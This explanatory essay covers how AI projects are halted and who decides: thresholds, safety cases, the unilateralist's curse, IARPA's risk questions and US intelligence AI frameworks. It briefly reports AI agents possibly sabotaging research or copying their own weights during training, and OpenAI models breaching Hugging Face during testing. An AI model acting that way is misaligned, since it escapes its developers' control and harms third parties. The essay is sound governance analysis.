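# Deciding when an AI system is too risky to build, and who decides

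## What a decision not to build involves

Companies make artificial intelligence (AI) systems by training models. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model performs well on large amounts of data. Frontier models, which are among the most capable yet built, can write software, assist research and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of these abilities could also do great harm. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) name cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the acquisition of biological weapons and loss of human control over AI systems. They trace much of this danger to a few large decisions, such as whether to start a big training run or release a finished model. Sometimes the right decision may be a halt, which means stopping the building, training, testing or use of a system, temporarily or permanently.

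A rule for halting development has to settle separately which test shows that a system is too dangerous and who has the power to stop it. Suppose a company promises to stop training any model that can design a new virus. That promise is a stopping criterion, a test stated in advance whose result obliges someone to halt. But it does not specify who runs the experiments, who judges a borderline result, or whether the chief executive can overrule that judgement.

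The power to veto a project does not by itself settle how much risk to accept. The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt model releases. The committee's chair testified that it had twice formally requested a delay, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in US aviation, a public body, the Federal Aviation Administration, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than any manufacturer. AI companies have mostly written and applied their own tests.

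### Where a halt can fall

An AI project can be halted at four points. A funder can refuse money before work begins. A developer can decline to start a training run, or stop one midway. Once the model exists, the developer can keep its own staff from using it, and it can withhold the model from the public. The decision about staff use concerns internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper (2026) define in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it.

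OpenAI halted work at three of the four points in 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports a pause during training. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* describes a pause in the internal deployment of an experimental model. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports a decision to withhold another model from the public.

Stopping an AI project early avoids both the expense and the danger of building the system, but the person who decides has less information. A funder has only a proposal to judge, while a company deciding on release has a finished model and test results, which is why many safety policies concentrate their checks at release.

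Testing an AI model just before release is too late to prevent some of its dangers. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says that testing before sale suits cars and children's toys because their main risk falls on the consumer. A powerful model can harm people who never use it, and METR describes how this could happen before release. Thieves could steal the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. Employees could secretly misuse the model. An AI agent could also pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights off the company's computers, and this could begin during training.

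In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach happened during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A ban on releasing unsafe models would not have prevented it, even if OpenAI had fully complied.

Training is also harder to reverse than use. A company can end misuse by its customers by withdrawing a model from the public, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that too. But METR notes that the weights remain, and that without strong security someone can still steal them.

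A release test may also examine a different system from the one that staff use. Kwon and Casper report that companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let them read private code or launch training runs. Outsiders see little of this because a model without customers produces no user complaints or press reviews. Whether existing law covers internal use depends partly on the meaning of "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines more than 20 legal texts and finds that in most of them the word could mean more than public or commercial release.

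Some companies have begun to run checks throughout the process. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) already required safeguards during development for models at its highest level of capability. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

### Four kinds of test

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers a duty, such as adding safeguards or stopping. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a risk, and most companies have chosen this kind of threshold. But Koessler and colleagues observe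 that risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society can defend itself.

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. US aviation guidance, for instance, allows failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Because such a limit applies to the harm itself, a regulator can hold cyberattacks and pandemics to the same standard. Its weakness is that it depends on estimates of the probability of harm, which are still very unreliable for AI.

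Under one of the two other tests, the decision-maker proceeds if the expected gain is larger than the expected harm. The other is a flat prohibition, under which nobody may build a certain kind of system, whatever the estimated harm or gain.

An invented case shows how much the tests' results can differ. A company wants to run a new model for one year. Its analysts put the residual risk, meaning the probability of a catastrophe that remains after safeguards are in place, at 1 in 10,000 for that year. The catastrophe would be an attack on power and water systems that kills 1 million people, so the expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 deaths. The analysts also expect the model's medical research to save 400 lives that year. In evaluations, the model fails to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but it rewrites its own training code without human approval.

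| Test | Rule | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Halt if the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen | It cannot | Proceed |
| Risk threshold | Halt if the yearly probability of an event with 1 million or more deaths is above 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the limit | Halt |
| Costs against benefits | Halt if expected deaths exceed expected lives saved | 100 deaths against 400 lives saved | Proceed |
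| Flat prohibition | Never run a model that rewrites its own training code without human approval | It does so | Halt |

The capability threshold would allow the model because it was written for pathogens, while the danger here is attacks on infrastructure. The risk threshold does not count the 400 lives saved. The weighing does, but at a probability of 1 in 2,500 the expected deaths equal the lives saved, so its answer reverses if the true probability is more than four times the estimate. Errors of that size are easy to make with events that have never happened. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles hard-to-measure harms badly. The prohibition needs no estimate, but it would also stop a harmless model with the same feature.

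If better safeguards cut the probability to 1 in 1 million, the model meets the risk threshold, but the prohibition still applies until the company redesigns the system.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit and make those its capability thresholds. In the invented case, the company would add skill at attacking power and water systems to its thresholds. Day-to-day decisions would then rest mainly on measured abilities. The risk limit would inform these decisions but not determine them, as long as risk estimates remain so poor.

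They also favour limits that companies set in advance, because a company with a finished model has strong reasons to find the model's risk acceptable. But a fixed limit tempts the company to lower its estimate of the risk rather than raise the limit.

Developers can also get around a limit through their choice of baseline. Many AI developers judge marginal risk, the difference between a new model's risk and that of something already in use, such as a competitor's model. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add at most 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of catastrophe. Ten models in a row can pass and together raise that probability by 1 in 10,000, which is the whole risk of the invented system. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this gradual rise across the industry.

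The stage of a project also limits the choice of test. Before training, a developer can only forecast a model's abilities, not measure them. But it does know how much computation it plans to use, and both the European Union and the United States have written rules that apply above a set amount. Computation is a crude guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models for closer study.

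### Burden of proof and safety cases

Often the evidence will not settle whether a system is safe enough to build. The decision then depends on who bears the burden of proof, that is, whether the developer must show that the project is safe or the objector must show that it is dangerous.

Suppose the analysts in the invented case can say only that the yearly probability of catastrophe lies somewhere between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. The limit of 1 in 1 million falls inside that range, so neither the developer nor the objector can show whether the probability is above or below it. With the same test and the same evidence, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. The project halts if the developer must show that the probability is below the limit, and goes ahead if the objector must show that it is above.

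*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would place more of this burden on developers. A failed attempt to find a dangerous ability is reassuring only if the testers thought of all the important threats, their practice tasks resemble the real ones, and they drew out the best performance the model can give. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, and they find that many cannot currently be well justified.

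Developers usually meet the burden of proof with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a main claim, for example that a model has less than a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a catastrophe during a year of use by staff. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, such as that the model cannot hack into a power company's network or, if it can, that monitoring will stop it in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results or records of attempts to defeat the safeguards. Reviewers can then challenge any step in the argument.

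Several industries use safety cases, and OpenAI has introduced them for its models. Engineers developed the method for mature technical systems, and Ziosi and colleagues report that it is less useful when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. An argument about known dangers cannot rule out unknown ones, and a long, orderly document may inspire more confidence than it deserves. The choice of reviewer therefore matters a lot, because a weak safety case may still be enough for a project to go ahead if the reviewer works for the developer and has no veto.

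### The unilateralist's curse

The discussion so far has been about a single decision-maker, but several companies may each be able to build the same dangerous system, and one company may contain several bodies that can each stop a project. The number of deciders affects the outcome even when all of them mean well and apply the same test. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use a simple model to explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

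Let V be the true value of a project to everyone, positive if the project does more good than harm. No actor knows V, so each forms an estimate, V + d, where d is a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors are independent across actors. Each actor proceeds if its estimate is above zero.

If a harmful project has V = −1, an actor wrongly proceeds only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 0.16. A single actor therefore holds back with probability 0.84, and all five hold back with probability 0.84⁵, or about 0.42. At least one proceeds in the remaining 58% of cases, compared with 16% if there were a single decision-maker.

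This happens because the most optimistic of the five estimates decides the matter, and the highest of several estimates tends to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who in 1859 imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, where they became a national pest. Many others could have introduced wild rabbits but had not.

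Vetoes produce the same error in reverse, because the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Suppose the project is good, with V = +1, and any one of five actors can block it. Each actor wrongly blocks it if its error is below −1, which again has a probability of 0.16, so at least one of the five blocks it about 58% of the time. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are in this position, since each can veto a resolution.

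Neither arrangement is better in general. Five separate vetoes almost always stop a harmful project, because it can proceed only if all five holders misjudge it. With V = −1, that happens about once in 10,000 times. But separate vetoes also stop many good projects, so they make most sense where wrongly proceeding would do far more harm than wrongly stopping.

A majority vote avoids both extremes. On the same assumptions, three or more of the five misjudge the project only about 3% of the time, whether its value is −1 or +1. Actors who cannot hold a vote can reduce the number of harmful projects by each requiring an estimate well above zero before proceeding. For projects whose values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best cut-off is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. They derive a principle of conformity from this, under which an actor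 concerned for the common good should become less willing to proceed alone, or to block alone, by enough to cancel the curse.

History gives some reason to doubt the principle. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it might not have improved the past, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, cites this concession against them. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US study of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right better than those who did damage. Most past mavericks also could not have caused an irreversible catastrophe, so their successes are weak evidence about projects that could.

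The figure of 58% depends on independent errors, but real decision-makers are rarely independent. AI companies read the same research, use similar tests and hire from one another. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas acknowledge in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that real agents are likely to have overlapping information. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of five actors wrongly proceeds would fall to about 41%. If all five made the same error, the chance would be 16%, as with one actor, and a majority vote would be no safer than a single judgement.

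The model also assumes that companies decide independently, without influencing one another. But a company that sees a rival start training may decide that its own restraint has become pointless, so one go-ahead can lead to others. The model also leaves out shared bias, since its errors are as likely to be too low as too high. If every company stands to profit from going ahead, their estimates may all be too high, in which case even a lone decision-maker would approve a harmful project more than 16% of the time.

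## The questions IARPA asked before funding research

The earliest chance to stop a dangerous technology comes when someone asks for money to develop it. In the US intelligence community, many such requests go to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). IARPA employs no researchers of its own, but pays universities, companies and laboratories to work on problems in fields from AI to biology. Lloren (2017), in *How IARPA’s Technologies Are Protecting the National Security of the United States*, writes that it was created in 2006, partly to avoid technological surprise. Jason Matheny, its director from 2015 to 2018, worried that IARPA might itself create something dangerous and lose control of it.

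### How a programme wins approval

IARPA follows the model of DARPA, the research agency of the US military. It hires scientists and engineers as programme managers, usually for three to five years, and lets each choose a hard problem and pay competing teams to solve it. Matheny (2017) described a biologist at IARPA who had more than $50 million to develop ways of spotting dangerous DNA sequences before a machine makes them.

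To start a programme, a manager first answers the Heilmeier questions. George Heilmeier wrote them while he was director of DARPA from 1975 to 1977, according to The Learning Agency's *Does The Heilmeier Catechism Need A 2.0?* An archived copy of IARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* from December 2020 has five, which ask in substance:

- what the manager wants to do
- who does it now, how, and where their methods fall short
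- what is new about the approach, and why it could work now
- what difference success would make
- how much time and money the work needs, and which tests will measure progress midway and at the end.

The manager then defends the idea in a "new-start pitch". In IARPA's podcast *High-Risk/High-Payoff Part 1*, the outgoing office director Rob Rahmer recalls repeated rounds of criticism and correction. Office directors check proposals before they reach IARPA's director, and Rahmer dropped some ideas because DARPA had already done the work. If the director approves, the manager receives a budget and invites research teams to apply. In IARPA's *Force Multipliers*, Catherine Marsh, a later director, describes adding a requirement for approval that at least one intelligence agency come to the pitch and say it wanted the result.

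Before a programme starts, IARPA also decides how much of it to keep secret. Secrecy excludes most academics because they lack security clearances. Marsh says staff ask what needs protection, from whom and why, and use the answers to mark the points at which work becomes secret or top secret. They repeat the review every six months. IARPA's *Research and Technology Protection* describes the need for classification as rare.

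### What Matheny added

The secrecy review is about how to protect a technology, but Matheny wanted managers to think about what would happen if the protection failed. In a 2023 Statecraft interview, *How to Predict the Future*, he argues that people who work behind guards and gates trust them too much. He would put the probability that someone steals an advanced classified technology at 10% or more.

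While director, Matheny told a conference held by The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that IARPA asked its managers whether they would regret inventing a technology if it did not stay secret, and whether its misuse could be catastrophic. IARPA also asked whether the technology had built-in safeguards that would stop a thief from using it against the United States, and whether it would help the United States more than other countries. At the Belfer Center's Harvard forum, *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, he said that IARPA asked about misuse and regret before funding any new research programme.

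The list that Matheny gave Statecraft is fuller. It covers six subjects:

1. **Speed of copying.** How soon could a major rival state turn the technology into a weapon after learning of it? How soon could a terrorist group with the resources that al-Qaeda had in the 2000s?
2. **Regret.** If the technology leaked, would the United States wish it had never developed it? How much of its lead would last once a competitor followed?
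3. **Misreading.** Could foreign intelligence services mistake the programme's purpose, and how could IARPA make that less likely?
4. **Defence.** Can defences come before the offensive capability, or at the same time?
5. **Design.** Can engineers make the technology harder to steal, copy or mass-produce?
6. **Red teams.** Which exercises, with people playing the adversary, would help answer the other questions, and whose judgement would the manager respect?

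The question about misreading reflects the security dilemma described in international relations. A rival that learns of a defensive project may mistake it for a weapon and build one of its own, which leaves both countries less safe.

Most of the six questions could lead a manager to redesign a programme rather than abandon it. Matheny's examples also concern redesign. He doubts that federal funders would have refused to develop the Internet even if they had foreseen its use for disinformation, but thinks they could have made it harder for senders to disguise themselves. He says the makers of DNA synthesisers never asked whether they could build in security from the start.

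There is no public evidence that the questions stopped any research. In these interviews, Matheny names no programme that IARPA refused or changed because of the answers, and the publicly explained cancellations had other causes. Rahmer ended his own programme, CAUSE, which forecast cyberattacks, after it lost access to the data needed to check its forecasts. One programme that analysed social media discarded all posts in English, which reduced its performance, but it did so to avoid collecting Americans' messages. Trajectory Magazine's *Quantum Leaps* notes that some IARPA programmes are classified, so a refusal on grounds of danger might never become public.

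### The questions applied to a tool that finds software flaws

Suppose a manager proposes an AI system that searches the software of power companies for flaws and writes repairs. This example is invented, but in a call for technology, IARPA (2026) asked for ways to handle the surge of flaws that frontier models are finding, including systems that write repairs and prove mathematically that the repairs are correct.

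A tool that finds flaws in power companies' systems is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, because a list of flaws shows an engineer what to repair and an intruder where to break in. A rival state that stole a copy would have little left to develop and might be ready to attack within three weeks, while a terrorist group might lack the computers to run it. Whether the United States would regret developing the tool then depends on how fast power companies install repairs. If they take six months, a theft could leave them exposed for most of that time.

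Foreign intelligence services might suspect that the programme was meant to find ways into their countries' power grids. IARPA could reduce this suspicion by publishing fixes for software that many countries use. To make the system harder to steal, IARPA could keep it on guarded government computers and release only the fixes. However, a skilled attacker can sometimes work out a flaw from its fix. A red team could test how much these measures help.

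It is harder to say whether the tool would favour the United States. Matheny says the country should be especially careful about developing cyberweapons, because it has more systems exposed to attack than its rivals. But this tool also repairs flaws, and in the United States Studies Centre's *Synthetic biotech DARPA for intelligence and AI regulation* he says it is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

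Neither the Heilmeier questions nor Matheny's additions cover whether someone else would build the technology anyway. Matheny calls this a blind spot in the Heilmeier list. The gap matters for the hypothetical tool because frontier models already find many flaws. Refusing to fund the tool would not keep that ability from attackers, and it might delay repairs.

The director now knows much more about the proposal and several ways to make it safer, but still has no rule for deciding whether to fund it. Some invented figures show what such a rule would have to add. Suppose the tool would prevent $1 billion of damage if it stayed secret but cause a net loss of $5 billion if someone stole it. With Matheny's 10% probability of theft, the expected value is 0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $5 billion, a gain of $0.4 billion. At 20%, it is a loss of $0.2 billion.

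A director who refused every programme with an expected loss would fund the tool at 10% and reject it at 20%. One who refused any technology whose theft could cost more than $2 billion would reject it in both cases. Matheny's questions include neither rule and set no other level of risk at which funding must be refused, so they are not a stopping criterion. They also don't assign the burden of proof, because they don't specify what happens when a manager cannot tell how much damage a theft would do.

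### Who had the final say

The director of IARPA decided whether to fund a programme. Congress controls only the agency's total budget. According to Matheny, congressional committees approve the budgets, and agencies such as IARPA then "freely decide how to allocate them".

IARPA belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, so its director has superiors who could presumably block a programme. Matheny credits James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, and two of Clapper's senior colleagues with supporting and protecting his research on human judgement, although they were not fully convinced it would work. Less sympathetic superiors might have ended that research. But when the moderator of the Harvard forum asked who his boss was and how he chose investments in AI, Matheny answered that IARPA had "quite a lot of latitude". He does not mention, in any of his accounts,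 a superior who overruled IARPA because a programme was too dangerous.

Congress was poorly placed to notice such a danger. In Government Executive's *Intel Community Scientist Subjects Contracts to Frequent Review*, Matheny said Congress was interested in the numbers of contracts, publications and technologies passed on to agencies. Those figures don't show how an adversary might use the results.

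IARPA also faced legal limits. It reviewed every programme for its effects on privacy and civil liberties, and separate rules cover how intelligence agencies use AI. A flaw-finding tool could easily pass a privacy review and still be disastrous if misused.

### Judgement against fixed rules

IARPA exists to fund research that may well fail. Matheny thinks such agencies should fund projects with roughly a 5% to 50% chance of success, and he told Government Executive that IARPA's 70% success rate was too high, a sign that it was picking easy problems. He cites stealth aircraft, which DARPA managers pursued although others insisted the designs would not fly. Strict rules might have screened out such ideas.

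Rules about misuse would also be difficult to write, because they would have to cover technologies that don't exist yet and unpredictable reactions by adversaries. A ban on tools that find ways into computer networks would rule out the hypothetical system, even if its main effect were to repair those networks.

This defence of judgement is weaker than it looks, because "high-risk" research can be risky in two senses. The research may fail and waste money, or it may succeed and someone may use the result to do harm. An agency can have good reasons to accept a 70% chance of failure but none to accept a 10% chance that a rival steals a dangerous tool. The second risk also falls largely on people outside the agency.

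IARPA sets numerical targets for the research it funds, spends about a quarter of its budget on independent testing, and ends work that falls short. MIST, a programme to store information in DNA, closed after 42 months because no team had met its targets, according to IARPA. The agency had no comparable limit for danger. Part of the reason may be that a laboratory can measure how well a technology works, whereas the harm from its theft depends on what the thief does with it.

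Even where IARPA cannot set a fixed number, it could require an outside red team to report on every proposal before the director decides. Matheny says suitable organisations already exist, among them RAND, a research institute he has since led. Their steady government funding lets them give unwelcome answers. Agencies like IARPA hire them to test whether a technology works, but rarely to imagine how an enemy would use a stolen copy.

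An outside team would also help with a conflict of interest. Programme managers answer the questions about their own proposals, and Matheny says they are judged mainly on whether they get a programme approved. He concedes people have little motivation to look for weaknesses in something they are spending time and money to build, and he wants red teams made up of people who are not the manager's friends. The director is less attached to any one proposal, but still runs an agency whose purpose is to start ambitious programmes.

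Involving more people would not necessarily improve the decision. Matheny considers discussion among experts one of the worst ways to choose research, because the loudest or most senior person often prevails. He prefers to average ratings that people have made separately. But averaging does not remove a bias that the raters share, and people who work for the same funder may all be too hopeful about its programmes.

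### Whether IARPA still asks them

It is not publicly known whether IARPA still uses Matheny's questions. They were not in the list on IARPA's website in December 2020, about two years after he left. In a more recent, undated job advertisement, ODNI, the office that contains IARPA, asks would-be programme managers to answer the same five Heilmeier questions. None of these concerns leaks, misuse or regret, although the advertised job includes responsibility for security plans and for compliance with rules on civil liberties and export control.

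The questions' absence from IARPA's website is only weak evidence that the agency has dropped them. Matheny described them as an addition to the Heilmeier list, so managers may have answered them only internally, and may still do so.

*IARPA Unveils Five AI-Focused Research Programs to Advance Intelligence Capabilities* (Smith, 2026) reports that IARPA's new programmes include an AI agent that answers intelligence questions from satellite data and a tool that works out where a video was filmed, partly from its sound. IARPA's 2026 call for technology requires applicants to submit a video covering the problem, the technical approach, the benefit to intelligence work and the price, but does not require them to discuss misuse. The call also invites software that can generate and vet ideas for new research programmes.

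## US rules for AI in intelligence agencies

IARPA's questions covered research on every kind of technology, and no answer to them obliged the agency to refuse a programme. The intelligence community also has rules specifically for AI. Judging by the public documents, these rules never set a condition under which an agency must refuse to build a system. They did set conditions under which an agency must not use one, but these lasted only from October 2024 to June 2026, when President Donald Trump rescinded the rules that contained them.

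### The ethics framework of 2020

The US intelligence community issued its first common guidance on AI in July 2020. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) announced a short set of principles and a longer guide to applying them. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* are meant to guide staff on "whether and how to develop and use AI", so in theory they cover a decision not to build a system. However, the six principles are broad commitments, such as respecting the law and making AI secure, and are too general to rule out any lawful proposal.

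The U.S. *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020) consists mostly of questions for the people who buy, build and use AI. Several concern whether to reject a system or stop using it. Staff should consider whether they need AI at all, whether another method would carry less risk, and whether the likely harms outweigh the likely benefits. They should also work out who will investigate if someone believes a system no longer meets the framework, and whether the investigator has the authority to restrict or stop its use.

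However, the framework does not require any action based on the answers. A team could conclude that its system would do more harm than good, record this and carry on without breaching the framework, which is, in its own words, "not a checklist". An agency could also answer that nobody had the authority to stop a system. The framework does require staff to test every system for accuracy before deployment, but it lets them choose how accurate the system must be.

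Like the questions Matheny added at IARPA, these questions can improve a decision without determining it. They cover more of a system's life, including maintenance and retirement, but none is about what a rival could do with a stolen copy.

The Washington Times (2024) reported in May that, without common rules, individual agencies had "drawn their own lines". Congress had already given the Director of National Intelligence until December 2024 to set common policies.

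### Bailey's conditions for deployment

Mark Bailey, a department chair at National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, argued for stricter conditions in *Understanding and Mitigating the Long-Term Risks of AI Operationalization* (2023). He wrote that before agencies deploy an AI system, they should be able to explain its decisions, align its behaviour with human ethical standards and control it. The paper gives his own opinion and was never policy.

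A neural network's output is hard to explain because it depends on millions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons. A driver who swerves to avoid a child can explain the choice to a jury, but engineers cannot find such an explanation by looking inside a self-driving car's network. Alignment is difficult because training can produce a system that pursues something other than what its programmers intended. Bailey compares this to honeybees. Natural selection favours an efficient hive, but worker bees sometimes lay their own eggs and then protect those offspring at the hive's expense.

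AI systems become harder to control as they begin to interact with one another. Intelligence agencies relied on a human "in the loop", a person who made the final decision. Bailey thought this was adequate for the systems of 2023, most of which did a single task, but did not expect it to remain so as AI became faster and more general. For instance, an analyst who had to approve 1,000 recommendations an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each.

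Taken literally, Bailey's conditions would require agencies to reject almost every large neural network, because researchers still cannot fully explain how such networks reach their outputs. Bailey does not go that far. He does not specify how much explanation is enough or who should judge it, and he concedes that there is no simple way to balance these risks against competition with other countries. The conditions concern deployment, so an agency could still build and test a system it did not understand.

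### How the 2024 framework worked

On 24 October 2024, President Joe Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It pressed agencies to adopt powerful AI with "responsible speed" and warned that the country could otherwise lose ground to its competitors. A companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, set limits on AI in national security systems, the computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military and classified work.

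The framework prohibited nine uses. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to make the final decision on someone's asylum claim. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Some of the prohibitions were conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had tested it rigorously and the estimates were overseen by trained staff. They could base an intelligence report solely on AI if the report carried a clear enough warning. All of the prohibitions applied only to using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing something on the list.

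None of the nine prohibitions depended on how capable a model was. An agency could use a model that could design a pathogen, as long as the use had a permitted purpose. A more general clause banned uses with "unacceptable levels of risk" but did not define that phrase.

The framework's next category after prohibited uses was high-impact uses, in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. The framework presumed that certain uses were high-impact, including labelling a person a suspected terrorist, designing or testing biological materials that someone could unintentionally turn into a weapon, and deploying malicious software that might spread by itself and whose code AI rewrites without human oversight. These uses remained legal, but an agency had to follow a set of minimum practices first.

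The agency began with a risk and impact assessment. In it, the agency described the system's purpose, showed that it expected a positive outcome and that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and recorded how the system might fail. The agency should not use the AI if the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh the unmitigated risks". It also had to test the system in realistic conditions, and should not use it unless the tests confirmed that the system worked and that safeguards would reduce the risks enough.

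These two tests came close to the stopping criterion that IARPA lacked, and they placed the burden of proof on the agency that wanted the system. But the framework's wording was "should not use" for these tests and "prohibited" for the nine banned uses, so an agency might have treated the tests as strong advice.

The first test left much to judgement, as the flaw-finding tool from the previous section shows. If the probability of theft is p, the expected benefit from a tool that stays secret is (1 − p) × $1 billion and the expected loss from a theft is p × $5 billion. The two are equal when p is one in six, or about 17%, so the agency should not use the tool if p is higher. At 15%, the expected benefit is $0.85 billion and the expected loss is $0.75 billion, but the framework did not specify whether a margin of that size was meaningful.

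The word "unmitigated" was also ambiguous. It most naturally refers to the risk that remains after safeguards, but it could refer to the risk before them. If guarded computers cut the probability of theft from 20% to 10%, the tool's benefits exceed its risks only on the first reading.

### Independent review and waivers

The framework required an independent evaluation of each high-impact system "to the extent practicable". The reviewer had to be someone who was not directly involved in developing the system, but could work for the same agency. The findings went to the agency's AI Governance Board, a committee of senior officials, and the framework did not give the reviewer a veto.

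The agency's chief AI officer was one of the officials who could act as reviewer, and also chaired the board or chose its chair. The same officer was responsible for removing barriers to the use of AI and was the only person who could grant a waiver. One person could therefore promote a system, review it and exempt it from the rules. Privacy and civil liberties officials provided a partial check because they reported directly to the head of the agency or the principal deputy.

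A waiver lasted up to a year, and the chief AI officer could renew it. To grant one, the officer had to determine in writing that following a minimum practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, would unacceptably obstruct critical operations, or would do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The head of the department and the president's national security adviser had to be notified within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

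Waivers did not apply to the nine prohibited uses. But the comparison of benefits and risks was one of the minimum practices, so the officer could waive a test that might have stopped a system.

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices, so the practices were fully in force for just over 13 months. No agency appears to have publicly named a system it refused to use because of them.

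### Whether the framework covered research

The framework applied to AI that agencies "developed, used, or procured", and it required training for officials who decide whether to develop AI systems, which suggests that it governed building as well as use. But its prohibitions concerned use, and agencies had to complete the minimum practices only "before using" a high-impact system. An agency could therefore spend years building a system before anyone had to compare its benefits with its risks.

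A footnote narrowed the framework further by exempting the "use of AI to carry out basic research or applied research", except where the research was meant to develop particular AI applications within the agency. This could be read to exempt AI only as a laboratory tool, such as when a chemist uses it to predict a protein's shape. On a broader reading, it also exempts most research on AI, because scientists who train and test an experimental model are using AI to do research.

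The flaw-finding tool could be exempt from the framework or covered by it. If IARPA paid a university to find out whether such a tool was possible, the work would seem to be exempt research. But if the National Security Agency had already asked for the tool for its own analysts, the exception would probably bring the project back under the framework. IARPA later required at least one interested agency at each pitch, which makes the two cases harder to distinguish. Even if the framework applied, officials could wait to compare the tool's benefits and risks until it was ready for use, although a rival could steal it from the university long before then.

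The list of high-impact uses included designing dangerous biological materials with AI, but a government laboratory that did so as basic research could have claimed an exemption under the same footnote. The footnote also exempted AI used under "controlled testing conditions" when an agency was carrying out the required tests, since otherwise a system would have had to pass the tests before the agency could run them. But testing can itself be dangerous, as the breach of Hugging Face later showed.

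### Who decided under Directive 505

On 17 January 2025, three days before the Biden administration ended, Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines signed Intelligence Community Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The directive put the framework into effect across the intelligence agencies. The Trump administration at first kept it, with a technical amendment to reflect the repeal of an order on diversity.

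The directive created a chief AI officer for the whole community and one for each agency. It left most decisions to the agencies.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who else hears of it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a system for use or reuse | The agency, through its own process | Other agencies can look up the model in a shared registry |
| Waive a minimum practice | The agency | The community's chief AI officer within 3 days, who then makes the waiver available to ODNI's civil liberties officer |
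| Attack the agency's own AI, for instance to test it | The agency's chief AI officer | Nobody named |
| Change a system in a way that could seriously disrupt another agency | The agency | The community's chief AI officer, normally at least 30 days ahead |
| Add restrictions or minimum practices for every agency | The community's chief AI officer, in consultation with a council of the agencies' officers | The agencies |

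The intelligence community's chief AI officer could write a new restriction for all the agencies, but had no express power to reject a particular system or cancel a waiver. The civil liberties officer received copies of waivers after agencies had issued them, and also had no veto over individual projects.

A practical argument for this arrangement is that the agency running an operation knows most about what a system will do there, and a central office might take months to learn it. But one agency's refusal did not bind the others, so the agency with the most favourable estimate of a system could approve it even after others had refused, as in the unilateralist's curse. The directive did not expressly require agencies to record the systems they refused, although such a record would have warned any agency that considered the same system later.

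A separate document from November 2024 covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies sell. *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026) describes it as the first attempt to apply the intelligence community's rules on collecting information to such models. It addressed how rules for databases apply to a model that stores patterns from its training data rather than the data itself. These rules concern privacy, so an agency could comply fully while using a model with dangerous abilities.

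### What NSPM-11 put in its place

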